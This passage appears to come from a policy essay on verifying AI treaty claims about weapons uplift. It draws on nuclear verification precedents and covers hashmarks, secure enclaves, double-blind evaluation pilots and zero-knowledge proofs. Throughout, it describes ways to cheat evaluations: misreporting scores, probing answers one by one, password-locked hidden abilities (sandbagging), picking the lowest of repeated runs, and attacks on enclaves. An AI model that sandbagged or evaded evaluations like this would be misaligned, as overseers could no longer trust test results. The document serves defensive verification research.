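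One remedy he considers is to mix in many less sensitive questions as decoys, but this makes the score harder to interpret. If only 10 questions out of 100 matter, a model could score 90% while missing all of them, or 10% while getting all of them right. Another remedy is to encrypt later questions with a key that depends on the answers to earlier ones, so that a developer whose model failed the first stage could never run the second.

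A hashmark also shows which answers are correct, because the developer compares them one by one. A future version might release only the total score, but the developer could still work out which answers were right by changing them one at a time. If a model scores 62 out of 100, and the score falls to 61 when the developer replaces its answer to question 17 with nonsense, the original answer was right. The parties to an uplift trial could limit the number of attempts, but nobody can do so for a test that anyone can download.

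For a treaty, the bigger problem is that the developer runs the test alone, so it can claim that its model did badly when it did well, or the reverse. Bricman writes that hashmarks are useful only to people who genuinely want to know what a model they can access can do. A hashmark therefore cannot support claim A, "our model is below the agreed limit", unless something else proves that the developer reported the score honestly.

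Hashmarking suits claim C, "your openly released model gives uplift", much better. The accuser could publish a hashmark, and the accused government could run it on its own copy of the model. The accuser cannot fake a match, because a match requires the model to produce the exact answer. The accused government's scientists could also read the question and the matching reply and decide whether the reply is dangerous. But a low score would not clear the model, since the accuser could say the testers had prompted it poorly.

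### What a secure enclave does

Claims A and B involve a secret model, and the rival may want to test it with secret questions. The two sides could run the test in a secure enclave, a part of a chip that encrypts what it processes so that the computer's owner cannot read it. This would allow a double-blind evaluation, in which the model's owner does not see the questions and the tester does not see the model weights.

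Chip makers designed enclaves for customers who rent computers from a cloud company. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain in *Double Blind Evals* that such a company could in theory look at its customers' data. It could also run a different program from the one a customer asked for and send back false results.

Whenever an enclave starts, the chip creates a key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and it destroys the key when the enclave stops. A technician who removed the memory and read it would find only scrambled data.

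Attestation protects against a switched program by having the chip sign a statement of exactly which software it is running. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to derive a private signing key. The manufacturer publishes a certificate that lets anyone check the chip's signatures. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control, from the firmware to the operating system to the test program. The chip then signs the hashes. The customer sends data only if the signature is valid and all the hashes match the expected ones. The customer also supplies a fresh random number for the chip to include in the signed statement, so that nobody can pass off an old statement as a new one.

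A matching hash shows which file the enclave is running, but not what that file does, so the software has to be reproducible. Its developers publish the source code and set up the compiler so that everyone who compiles the code gets the same file, bit for bit, and therefore the same hash. A tester can rebuild the software herself or leave this to someone she trusts. If the published hash does not belong to the published code, one honest person who rebuilds it can expose the substitution. This partly solves the UK–Norway team's problem of linking readable code to the binary on the chip. But if everyone uses the same rigged compiler, all the copies will contain the same hidden addition.

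Intel and AMD keep the code in the lowest layers secret, so nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild it. Trask and colleagues accept this because users already depend on the manufacturer for attestation. They add that the same low-level code runs on every customer's chip, so a cloud company cannot alter it to target one victim. The arrangement is safe as long as the cloud company and the manufacturer do not collude against the user.

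That is a reasonable assumption for a research institute testing a commercial model. A Chinese government tester would see it differently, because Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies. If an American cloud company also owned the computer, Chinese officials would have to trust that Washington could not get the chipmaker and the cloud company to cooperate.

### Two secrets in one enclave

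An enclave protects one customer from the cloud company, whereas a double-blind evaluation has to protect two parties from each other. An enclave can do this too, as a classic puzzle illustrates. Two millionaires want to know who is richer without disclosing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that compares the two balances, reports whose is larger and deletes everything. Both check the attestation to confirm that the enclave is running this program, and then send in their balances.

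An AI test is harder because some of the program is secret too. The code that runs a company's model may contain trade secrets, but a tester who cannot read it has to worry that it will copy the questions and send them out. Trask and colleagues' solution relies on any such code being made up of elementary operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers. These operations are public, reveal nothing about the model and cannot send data anywhere. The company may therefore hide part of its code if a checking program confirms that the hidden part uses only operations from an agreed list. The tester may hide parts of the evaluation code under the same rule.

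OpenMined, a non-profit organization that develops privacy software, wrote a program called PySyft to manage the process:

1. The parties agree to run a test, and one of them rents the enclave. This gives it no special access, except that it can switch the enclave off.
2. Each party requests an attestation and checks it.
3. If necessary, they exchange mock versions of the model and the questions, so that each can write code that works with the other's.
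4. Each party uploads its code and its secret material through an encrypted connection.
5. Each party reviews the other's code, including the confirmation for any blacked-out parts, and approves it.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whoever the parties have agreed should receive it, and shuts down.

The off switch matters more between rivals than between business partners. A government that expected a bad result could stop the run and blame a technical fault. The parties would need a rule that counts repeated interruptions as a failure, like the rule for a host that refuses to release its neutron images.

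### A rehearsal with GPT-2

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a rehearsal that OpenMined held in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. The participants used GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, in place of Anthropic's own models, and five rows from a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio in place of the institute's confidential questions. The enclave was in Microsoft's cloud, on an NVIDIA H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) of the kind that runs large AI models.

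With everyone on the same call, it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write, approve and run the evaluation. Loading the data, computing and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest, about 96% of the time, agreeing on what the computer should do, even though the test had only five rows and nobody had anything to hide. Participants said they would like a simple sign that the enclave was secure, like the padlock in a web browser, rather than so much technical detail. Treaty inspectors, however, would need someone to check the mechanism behind that sign, just as they would for the indicator lamps on a warhead information barrier.

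The rehearsal also let the researcher who wrote the evaluation see GPT-2's internal design. That did no harm because GPT-2 is public, but a company would want to hide the design of its best model. The list of permitted operations came later as a way to keep that design hidden.

### Attestable Audits and their cost

A double-blind test can show how one model performed on one day. To use the result in an agreement, a rival would also have to know that the model people use afterwards is the one that was tested. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, designed at the University of Cambridge, that links the test result to the model in use.

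After the test, the enclave publishes a signed record containing the score and the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. When someone later wants to use the model, another enclave loads it and compares its hash with the one in the record. If the hashes differ, the enclave does not run the model. If they match, the enclave signs each reply, so the user can prove which model produced it.

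This would catch a developer that tested a weak model and released a stronger one to the public, which is a version of the initialization problem. But the system only confirms what is inside the enclaves, so the parties would need another way to find an unrecorded model that a state ran on ordinary computers in a secret building.

The Cambridge team built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves, which ran on ordinary processors without a GPU. They tested a small version of Llama 3.1, an openly released model from Meta, with 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. They stored the model's weights at lower precision to fit it into the enclave.

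| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy on general-knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 processor cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, GPU, weights at higher precision | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The enclave slowed the processor by only about 10%, but it cost 2.2 times as much per token (a short piece of text, often part of a word) as the ordinary processor, mainly because Amazon's enclaves required a larger machine. The lack of a GPU raised the cost much more, and the enclave ended up costing about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. The paper gives this figure as 21.7, but in its own table that is the ratio between the ordinary processor and the GPU.

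These sums are small for a government. A test with 500 questions and 400 tokens per question would cost about $12 and take 30 hours in the enclave, compared with 24 cents and 17 minutes on the GPU. The delay would be a problem for larger models and longer tests. Schnabl and colleagues expected enclaves on GPUs to reduce the extra cost to perhaps five times. Both pilot teams cite an NVIDIA figure of less than 5% extra computing for the H100.

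Cutting the precision of the weights could be a more serious weakness than the cost. Accuracy was 7.5 percentage points lower in the enclave than on the GPU, partly because of the lower precision. In an uplift test, the reduced model might stay below the limit while the full model exceeded it. The Cambridge system can prove that the reduced model came from the full one, but not that the two are equally capable.

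Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. The United States and China, for example, might use one American and one Chinese chip. A cheater would have to defeat both chips to fake the result convincingly. But the model and the questions would have to go into both enclaves, so a flaw in either chip could expose them.

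### The Gemini pilot of 2026

Google DeepMind announced a double-blind evaluation with real secrets on 27 August 2026. Until then, outside testers had mostly sent their questions in readable form to the company whose model they were testing, and relied on its promise not to store them. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares the problem to a student who has seen the exam questions in advance. The comparison has some basis. Research cited by Trask and colleagues found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of about half of 31 models.

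The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the enclave was on a single H100 in Google's cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested the model first. It used reserve prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own secret prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the testers could not see the weights and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or replies.

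The pilot was an advance on the rehearsal with GPT-2 because both sides entrusted something valuable to the enclave. But every account of the pilot comes from organizations that took part in it, and the technical paper gives no scores and describes several gaps in the protection.

Under the plan, Google could hide only code made up of permitted operations, but rewriting Gemini's software to meet this requirement was too much work for the pilot. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code that handled its prompts, and no program confirmed that the hidden parts were harmless. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it.

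The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, and outsiders have validated its build process. But that process uses private signing keys, so nobody without those keys can produce an identical file and compare the hashes.

Google owned the model and ran the cloud, and it also helped to vouch for the enclave, because its own services signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI still depended on Google much less than if it had sent the prompts in readable form, but a rival government could hardly accept one company in all three roles.

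AVERI decrypted the replies and its staff graded them, so it received far more than a yes or no. Gemini's owner could not check the grading because it saw neither the prompts nor the replies. The enclave would not have stopped AVERI from grading the replies unfairly to make Gemini look dangerous.

The parties could put an automatic grader inside the enclave and release only the final score. Both would have to approve the grader, the model's owner without seeing the questions. Approval would be fairly easy for questions with one exact answer, like those in a hashmark. If a question asked for an explanation of a failed experiment, the grader would probably have to be another AI model, and the two sides might dispute its grading.

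The pilot tested for harmful responses rather than uplift. Testers judged Gemini's responses to AILuminate prompts on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. A model with extensive knowledge of weapons can do well on such a test by refusing to answer, and a model can do badly by giving advice that sounds dangerous but would not work. The 2025 biology trial avoided both problems by leaving out the safety filters and measuring what people achieved.

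An enclave could run a question set about weapons knowledge much as it ran AILuminate. It could not contain a trial with human participants, but attestation could at least show that they used the same model throughout.

Keeping the questions secret also stops a developer from training its model to fail those specific questions. But the developer could guess from the purpose of the test that the questions will be about biology, and weaken the model's answers on the whole subject. An enclave would still run the weakened model correctly and sign the result.

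Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now delay double-blind testing more than computing does. They also want to move to clusters of connected GPUs, because the largest models no longer fit on a single GPU. A cluster has more places where information could escape. For instance, the team behind the 2024 rehearsal warned that the timing of messages between chips might reveal something about a model's design.

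### Chips in a hostile state's hands

The Gemini pilot protected cooperating organizations from each other. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider the case where one party is a well-resourced state with a reason to cheat. They judge that methods for secure outside testing are "nearly solved in theory" for basic evaluations, but they doubt that existing hardware is secure enough for one country to rely on when testing another's models.

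Scher and Thiergart doubt this because NVIDIA did not design its enclaves to resist advanced physical attacks, and because AI chips have not yet had the years of real-world testing that would justify confidence in them. Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in other enclaves, and someone with the machine in their own laboratory can attack it in more ways than a remote hacker can. If current chips turn out to have unfixable flaws, Scher and Thiergart think it could take several years to reach high confidence even in the basic guarantees that the testers have the right model and that no secrets leak.

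A successful attacker might read the model weights and weapons questions in the enclave, and these cannot be recalled once a rival has copied them. An attacker who extracted the chip's private key could also sign false attestations that a model had passed a test it never took.

The side that controls the building would have the best opportunity to cheat. An American data centre would put China's test questions at risk, and China would have to worry about forged results, while a Chinese data centre would put the American model's weights at risk. Scher and Thiergart suggest a mutually trusted data centre, which both sides consider unlikely to leak. The two countries could guard it jointly, as the United States and Russia did with their radiation detectors. They would still have to confirm that the model brought there was the right one.

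*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware built for this situation. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors the data and instructions going in and out. If somebody tried to open the enclosure, a separate circuit, much like the AVNG's watchdog, would erase all the secrets inside, including the signing key. The design would be public, and the parties would monitor the supply chain to prevent anyone from inserting a rigged part.

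With such chips, a state could prove that a model had scored below an agreed limit without revealing the model or its answers. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect that early versions may have to compromise on security. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Somebody still needs to build the enclosures and let hostile experts try to break them, a kind of test that the nuclear machines mostly lacked.

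In the meantime, inspectors could sit beside the developer's staff and watch them run the tests. Scher and Thiergart point out that the right amount of access is hard to set, because inspectors need enough to be sure they have the right model, but too much would reveal its secrets. Luvania's inspectors faced the same difficulty at the gates of Torland's weapons site.

Better chips also would not ensure that the test itself is effective. Scher and Thiergart regard secure testing as a fairly narrow technical problem and effective testing as a long scientific effort. Testers may not know how to bring out a model's full ability, and a developer may have trained the model to hide it. Petrie and colleagues think the special chips might confirm that no such training took place, but that this would be very difficult to do without exposing the developer's methods.

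### Proofs of a model's output

A zero-knowledge proof could replace trust in the chip. The developer would use it to show that a particular set of weights, given particular questions, produced replies with a particular score. The proof could be a zkSNARK, the short type that Perry and Zhukov used for warhead records. The rival would check it on its own computer, without seeing the weights or relying on Intel, NVIDIA or a cloud company.

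Bricman suggested combining such proofs with hashmarks. The developer would prove that it had used the published questions and hashes and had counted the matches correctly, so it could no longer misreport the score for those weights. In 2023 he described the necessary software as at an early stage.

The main obstacle is the amount of computing that proofs of this kind require. Schnabl and colleagues describe them as "orders of magnitude slower" than their enclave but give no exact figure. If a proof made the Cambridge prototype 1,000 times slower, each token would take about nine minutes and a 400-token reply about two and a half days. Proofs may be practical for a few short answers from a small model well before they are practical for a long conversation with a leading model.

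A proof would also protect only one of the two secrets, because the developer has to run the calculation itself and so needs the questions in readable form. This rules out a double-blind evaluation, but it is no drawback for a hashmark, whose questions are public.

The developer could also exploit the randomness in a model's answers. The same model may answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so a developer that wanted a low score could repeat the test many times and prove only the lowest score. To prevent this, both sides could contribute to the random numbers before the test. The proof would then tie the score to one run of one set of weights. The rival would still have to find out whether the developer uses those weights.

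## Where the nuclear precedent fits AI tests and where it fails

Warhead inspections and AI tests both must produce a result that a suspicious outsider can believe without seeing the evidence. The table compares who holds the secrets, what the result is measured against and how someone could cheat.

| Case | What is secret | Who holds it | What is measured | What serves as reference | How one could cheat |
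|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute machines | Mass and composition of the plutonium | Host | Neutrons and gamma rays | Unclassified plutonium of known mass | Present a dummy with enough weapon-grade plutonium |
| Templates at Pantex | The warhead's radiation pattern | Host, with the template under seal | Similarity of two spectra | An item accepted as genuine | Supply a fake reference item |
| UK–Norway barrier | Isotope ratio, building and container | Host | Gamma rays | Standard plutonium samples | Rig the box or hide another source nearby |
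| Zero-knowledge comparison | The warhead's image or composition | Host | Difference between two items | An item accepted as genuine | Supply a fake reference item |
| 2025 biology trial | Nothing, though a treaty version might hide the tasks | Trial organizers | Share of novices who succeed | A group with internet only | Choose recruits or supervise groups unevenly |
| NNSA's work with Claude | Weapons knowledge and test findings | NNSA | Labels on invented prompts | NNSA's judgement | Leave gaps in the list of indicators |
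| Hashmarks | Answers | Question writers | Exact matches | Hashed answers | Misreport the score |
| Gemini pilot | Weights and prompts | Google and the testers, respectively | Harmful replies | The testers' grading | Submit a weakened model or grade unfairly |

The host holds all the important secrets in the nuclear cases, but the tester holds some of them in the AI cases. This difference changes which nuclear methods still work.

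### The test is now part of the secret

An inspector could know everything about how the AVNG worked, because only the object being measured was secret. Plutonium's gamma energies are in textbooks, the two governments had agreed on the thresholds, and Britain and Norway published the software for their own information barrier. In an uplift test, the questions and marking scheme must also stay secret, because they reveal what the tester knows about making weapons. The model's owner therefore cannot examine the most important part of the test, even if the parties build the rest openly.

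*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), gives two more reasons to hide a test. Good testers have methods for getting a model's best performance, and a rival could use them to improve its own models. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" raised scores on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some models. A rival could also use a scored test to check whether each change to its model has brought it closer to the dangerous ability. A plutonium detector carries much less of this risk, because measuring the same plutonium again doesn't help anyone build a warhead.

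A hidden test can also threaten the model's owner. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, gives the example of a tester who secretly checks whether a military's model recognizes a particular camouflage pattern. The owner would want to screen the test for such questions, the tester would want to inspect the screening program, and so on without end. The report does not claim to have solved this. Its suggestions include letting assessors from neutral states see more than either rival could, and having several governments write their own hidden tests, so that a result far out of line with the others would prompt a closer look.

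Cryptography helps less when the answer comes from a laboratory. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) studies claims that a computer cannot check alone, such as a medical conclusion that depends on a physician's answers or a claim about a molecule that needs a toxicity test. An uplift trial is similar, because no cryptographic proof could show that the novices did the work.

### Kilograms and uplift

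Two governments agree on what a kilogram is, so if they dispute a machine's measurement of plutonium, they can test the machine on a piece of known mass and see how far off the reading is. No such standard exists for uplift, because the result depends on the tasks, the people and the comparison group. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes before they happen. Some researchers are trying to infer a model's abilities from its internal workings, but this does not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

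Plutonium is also essential to a plutonium warhead, so a reliable finding of "no plutonium" rules one out. No known test question can rule out weapons uplift from an AI model in the same way. A model that cannot explain how to grow a virus may still help somebody store one, and that person may learn how to grow it elsewhere.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes confirming that a model scored below an agreed figure from working out whether that figure addresses the danger. Its methods deal with confirmation, as information barriers do. Two governments could trust the barrier completely and still disagree about whether a score of 40% is safe.

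### A weaker model or a different one

Plutonium emits neutrons whether or not a detector is present, but a developer can train a model to do badly when it is tested. Harack and colleagues describe a model that shows its full ability only when the user includes a password. Testers without the password might find no trace of the hidden ability. Even when nobody is cheating, users keep discovering new abilities for months after a model's release. A test score therefore shows only the minimum that a model can do.

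Switching models is easier to prevent, because the parties can match the hashes of the tested and deployed weights. Scher and Thiergart would also match the program code.

Harack and colleagues also propose random checks once the model is in use. The developer commits to a hashed record of every exchange. The inspector picks some exchanges at random, and a trusted computer reruns them with the declared weights and the same random numbers. If the developer used those weights, the new replies should be identical to the recorded ones, although getting computers to reproduce them exactly takes some engineering. If 300 checks find no mismatch, the inspector can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the recorded exchanges came from another model, because at a rate of 1% the chance of missing every one would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

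Matching the weights does not show that the model had the same abilities during the test as it has in use. The same model can do more if the developer gives it longer to reason, connects it to other tools or combines it with other models, so the parties would have to test and match the whole setup. Matching the weights also would not reveal a hidden ability, because the tested file and the deployed file would both contain it.

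Harack and colleagues suggest looking for hidden abilities by using the developer's training method to build small models on known data. The results would indicate how capable the large model ought to be, and if it performed much worse, the developer might have weakened it. But the training method could be the developer's most sensitive secret.

Matching also does not reveal a second model in another building. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that a state might be able to hide a facility with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record what known clusters do, but it does not cover undeclared computers. The version of Gemini in the double-blind pilot ran on a single H100, so a facility much too small to detect could run many copies of a model of that size.

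### New versions and perfect copies

A warhead template remains useful for as long as that type of warhead stays in the arsenal, but AI companies replace their leading models within months. Automated question sets could be rerun for each new model, and the special chips proposed by Petrie and colleagues could prove that a developer ran such tests at regular intervals during training. Trials with hundreds of novices could not be repeated that often, so an agreement would have to rely on question sets most of the time and use occasional trials to check that the scores still predict what people can do with a model's help.

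Copying also makes it impossible to confirm that a model is gone. An inspector who watches engineers dismantle a warhead knows that there is one fewer, but engineers who delete a model in front of an inspector may have kept other copies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites earlier work that found no direct nuclear parallel to the risk from releasing model weights.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) goes further and calls AI development "fundamentally unverifiable", because developers can copy weights instantly and train models in secret. It adds that testing for a dangerous ability requires somebody to build a system that might have it. This is a good argument against promises to withdraw a model, but it is too sweeping to apply to all AI agreements. Training the largest models still takes buildings full of chips, which inspectors can count.

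AI models are easier to inspect than warheads in one respect. Genuine copies of a model are identical to the last bit, so inspectors can reject any copy that differs at all. TRIS has to allow for differences between genuine warheads, so a good fake might pass.

### Checking a hidden test on open models

The AVNG's operators measured known plutonium in open mode and then checked that the lamps gave a matching result in secure mode. Two governments could check a hidden uplift test in a similar way, by running it on openly released models of known ability. This is an inference from the nuclear case, not an established method. In the closest published idea, Harack and colleagues suggest that researchers develop public code and data for checking private tests.

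The parties could rank five open models by their scores on public biology tests, then run the hidden test on all five inside an enclave and show both sides the scores. A test unrelated to biological knowledge would have only a 1 in 120 chance of putting the models in the same order. The check would also expose a program rigged to rate every model as dangerous.

The five models would need to include some above the agreed limit and some below it. At Sarov, the plutonium pieces lay on both sides of the 2 kg threshold, so the observers saw both red and green lamps. If every open model is below the uplift limit, nobody can check that the test detects a dangerous one. That check requires an open model above the limit, which would mean that anyone can already download a model the limit was meant to prevent.

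The tester could also download the same five models in advance and make sure the test treats them correctly. The operators at Sarov dealt with a similar worry by filling in a groove so that the machine would treat a known object as classified. In an AI test, the secret model's owner could retrain some of the open models so that the tester would not recognize them. But the owner could also use altered models to find out what the hidden questions cover, so the parties would need to limit how many altered models are allowed.

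A more basic difference from plutonium is that no law links textbook biology to secret weapons questions. Neutrons from a classified object obey the same physical laws as neutrons from a test piece, so success with the test piece is a reason to expect success with the classified object. A hidden AI test, however, could rank the open models correctly because of its general questions even if the answers to its weapons questions were wrong.

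Public test scores are also a poor substitute for a plutonium standard of known mass. A better standard would come from an open trial with human participants, harmless tasks and two open models, one weak and one strong. The hidden test would have to reproduce the difference found in the trial. Such a trial would be expensive, but the model files never change, whereas plutonium standards slowly decay. With or without the trial, the check would be worth doing because it would catch honest mistakes and crude rigging, although it could not show that the secret questions were good ones.

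### A dangerous model as the reference item

With templates, the two sides do not need to agree on a mass. I again infer, not from established practice, that two governments could likewise agree that one existing model is dangerous and then check only whether a new model does as well on a hidden test. They would not need a unit of uplift.

Suppose the reference model answers 120 of the test's 200 questions correctly and the new model answers 90. The new model is 15 percentage points behind. The standard deviation of such a difference is about 5 points, so the new model is clearly weaker on this test. If it had answered 114 correctly, it would be 3 points behind, which could easily be chance. Each government could use its own hidden test, as long as both used the same reference model.

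A match with a reference model that both sides fear would support the claim that a new AI model is about as capable, but a mismatch would not show that the new model is safe. A container that does not match one warhead's template may hold a different type of warhead. Similarly, a new model may do worse than the reference overall but still provide the one step that a weapon-maker is missing.

The initialization problem also arises here, because somebody has to establish that the reference model is dangerous. If the model is open, both governments can run a trial with it, but weapon-makers can use it too, so a new model of equal ability might give them little extra help. If the model is secret, its owner has to put it in the enclave, and the rival needs some other reason to believe it is dangerous.

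### Judging the three claims

**Claim A, "our model is below the agreed limit", is the hardest to confirm.** Hashes, enclaves and random checks might one day show that a particular file, used in particular data centres, scored below the limit on the rival's test, but they could not show that the state had no other model. Even for that file, a low score would not rule out greater abilities. The rival could ask to do its own prompting and retraining inside the enclave, which would make a low score more convincing but give the rival more access. A pass would be fair evidence if the state had little reason to cheat, but weak evidence if it had a strong reason.

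**The first half of claim B, "our model gives uplift", suits these methods much better.** The party making the claim only has to show that the ability exists, and an enclave with no outside connection would stop a human expert from typing the replies. Comparing the score with that of an agreed reference model would give it some meaning. But the rival would have to supply the questions and so risk exposing them.

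The second half, "yours may soon", remains a forecast. The speaker could run the same questions on its earlier models, and a steady rise in scores would make the forecast more plausible. In the War on the Rocks article *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that mutual warning is a weaker bargain than a limit on capability but still useful, because both sides can continue developing AI. He considers such a bargain most plausible when neither side can be sure a temporary lead will last. His example is advance notice of large training runs, which inspectors could check against chips and electricity use. Claim B would instead give warning of an ability, which might reveal more to the rival but would be harder to check.

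**Claim C, "your openly released model gives uplift", avoids most of the problems with the model.** The remaining doubt is about the accuser's hidden questions. As with Alice's buckets in the zero-knowledge example, the accuser could reduce this doubt by committing to 200 questions and answers, publishing their hashes, and then letting the accused government choose ten at random to read. If one-fifth of the questions were worthless, the ten would include at least one worthless one about 90% of the time. But the accuser would reveal those ten questions, so it might leave its most sensitive ones out of the 200.

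### How much preparation could achieve

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, treaties limiting American and Russian weapons, and test bans. Encouragingly, it finds that the strongest inspection system for each kind of treaty has had no known major failure. Weaker earlier systems failed, most notably in Iraq, which nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections.

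Baker argues that preparation could reduce the main foreseeable problems of checking AI training to a level that states have managed before. Engineers would have to develop ways to inspect chips without exposing the data on them, and governments would have to set up a limited inspection system that they could expand later. Some of the concessions states would have to make have precedents. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

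But the successes of nuclear verification came from counting missiles, tracking nuclear material and detecting explosions. According to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026), no state has yet tried to verify the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an arms control agreement with another party. Confirming the result of an uplift test is more like that untried task than like counting missiles. Baker's argument is about training on large numbers of specialized chips, so it supports limits on computing better than limits on uplift.

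The later report by Baker and colleagues does consider a rule close to an uplift limit. Developers would have to test how much a future model increases access to weapons of mass destruction before they could deploy it widely. Inspectors would need to confirm four things:

- The declared model is genuine.
- The test result is genuine.
- The state has accounted for all use of its known data centres.
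- The state has no hidden data centres.

The report proposes six largely independent layers of checking. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data travelling between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. The human layers may matter most against a deliberately weakened model, because the developer would probably need several engineers to weaken it and any of them might reveal it.

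The technical layers are far from ready. Baker and colleagues expect states could get around them until research makes substantial progress. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), a preprint from November, says that passive monitoring of chips relies on tamper-resistant connections and trustworthy monitoring software that do not yet exist. It examines power measurements as an alternative, but leaves open whether they would work against a dishonest operator. The six layers also cover only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, while a stolen or copied model can run on far fewer.

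Harack and colleagues make pessimistic assumptions, for instance that developers can spread training across many small sites. They still judge that states, which cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today, could do so after about five years of serious effort. Their plan includes a neutral data centre that the rivals would build and guard together. They would also combine independent checks. If a cheater has a 20% chance of beating one check and a 5% chance of beating another, the chance of beating both is 1%. The calculation fails if one trick defeats both, such as a hidden ability that neither check can detect.

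Five years of work might produce secure computers but no good uplift test. The Oxford-led team acknowledges that finding hidden abilities could remain difficult even with full access to the model and its training data. One of its proposals is to cap models at a size below that of the smallest model that could plausibly be dangerous. This would replace uplift with something easier to measure, much as earlier treaties counted missiles instead of warheads. The parties would have to lower the cap whenever developers learned to make small models more capable.

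In the meantime, Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could more safely work together on verification methods and shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, than on joint testing. They cite a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorized nuclear detonations. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. A partner in joint work on AI verification could build in a hidden way to fake compliance, so the team suggests developing the tools openly and paying people to find faults.

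This approach arguably postpones the hardest part, since a secure enclave is of little use if neither government trusts the test run inside it. However, Bucknall and colleagues do not rule out joint work on testing. Rivals could study the basic science of evaluation or test models for less sensitive problems, such as a tendency to give false information. Britain and Norway similarly practised on cobalt-60 before moving to plutonium. American and Chinese testers could learn how to run a double-blind test this way, but not whether their weapons questions were any good.

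Daley doubts that better technology will necessarily make agreement easier. Inspectors who see more can be surer that a state is complying, but they also learn more about its laboratories and military. The state then restricts access, which leaves more doubt, and opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand closer inspection. Even with a technically perfect system, states would still have to decide how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a proposed nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven, but neither figure came from seismology.

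There are two good replies. First, *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that states could reduce the exposure with fairly minor efforts, such as separating the computers that train the most advanced AI from those the military uses. It adds that governments would accept a relatively high risk of leaks if the treaty were valuable enough. Second, the zero-knowledge protocol for warheads shows that more certainty does not always require more disclosure. Repeating the test makes a cheater much less likely to escape detection, but the inspector still learns nothing about the design if the equipment works perfectly.

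Daley accepts that such a protocol can limit what its output reveals, but says it cannot limit what a government might infer by combining that output with other intelligence. His argument applies most strongly to claim A, because an inspector looking for hidden abilities will want to retrain the model, examine how the developer built it and interview the staff. It applies least to claim C, where the model is already public and the accuser decides how many of its own questions to risk revealing.
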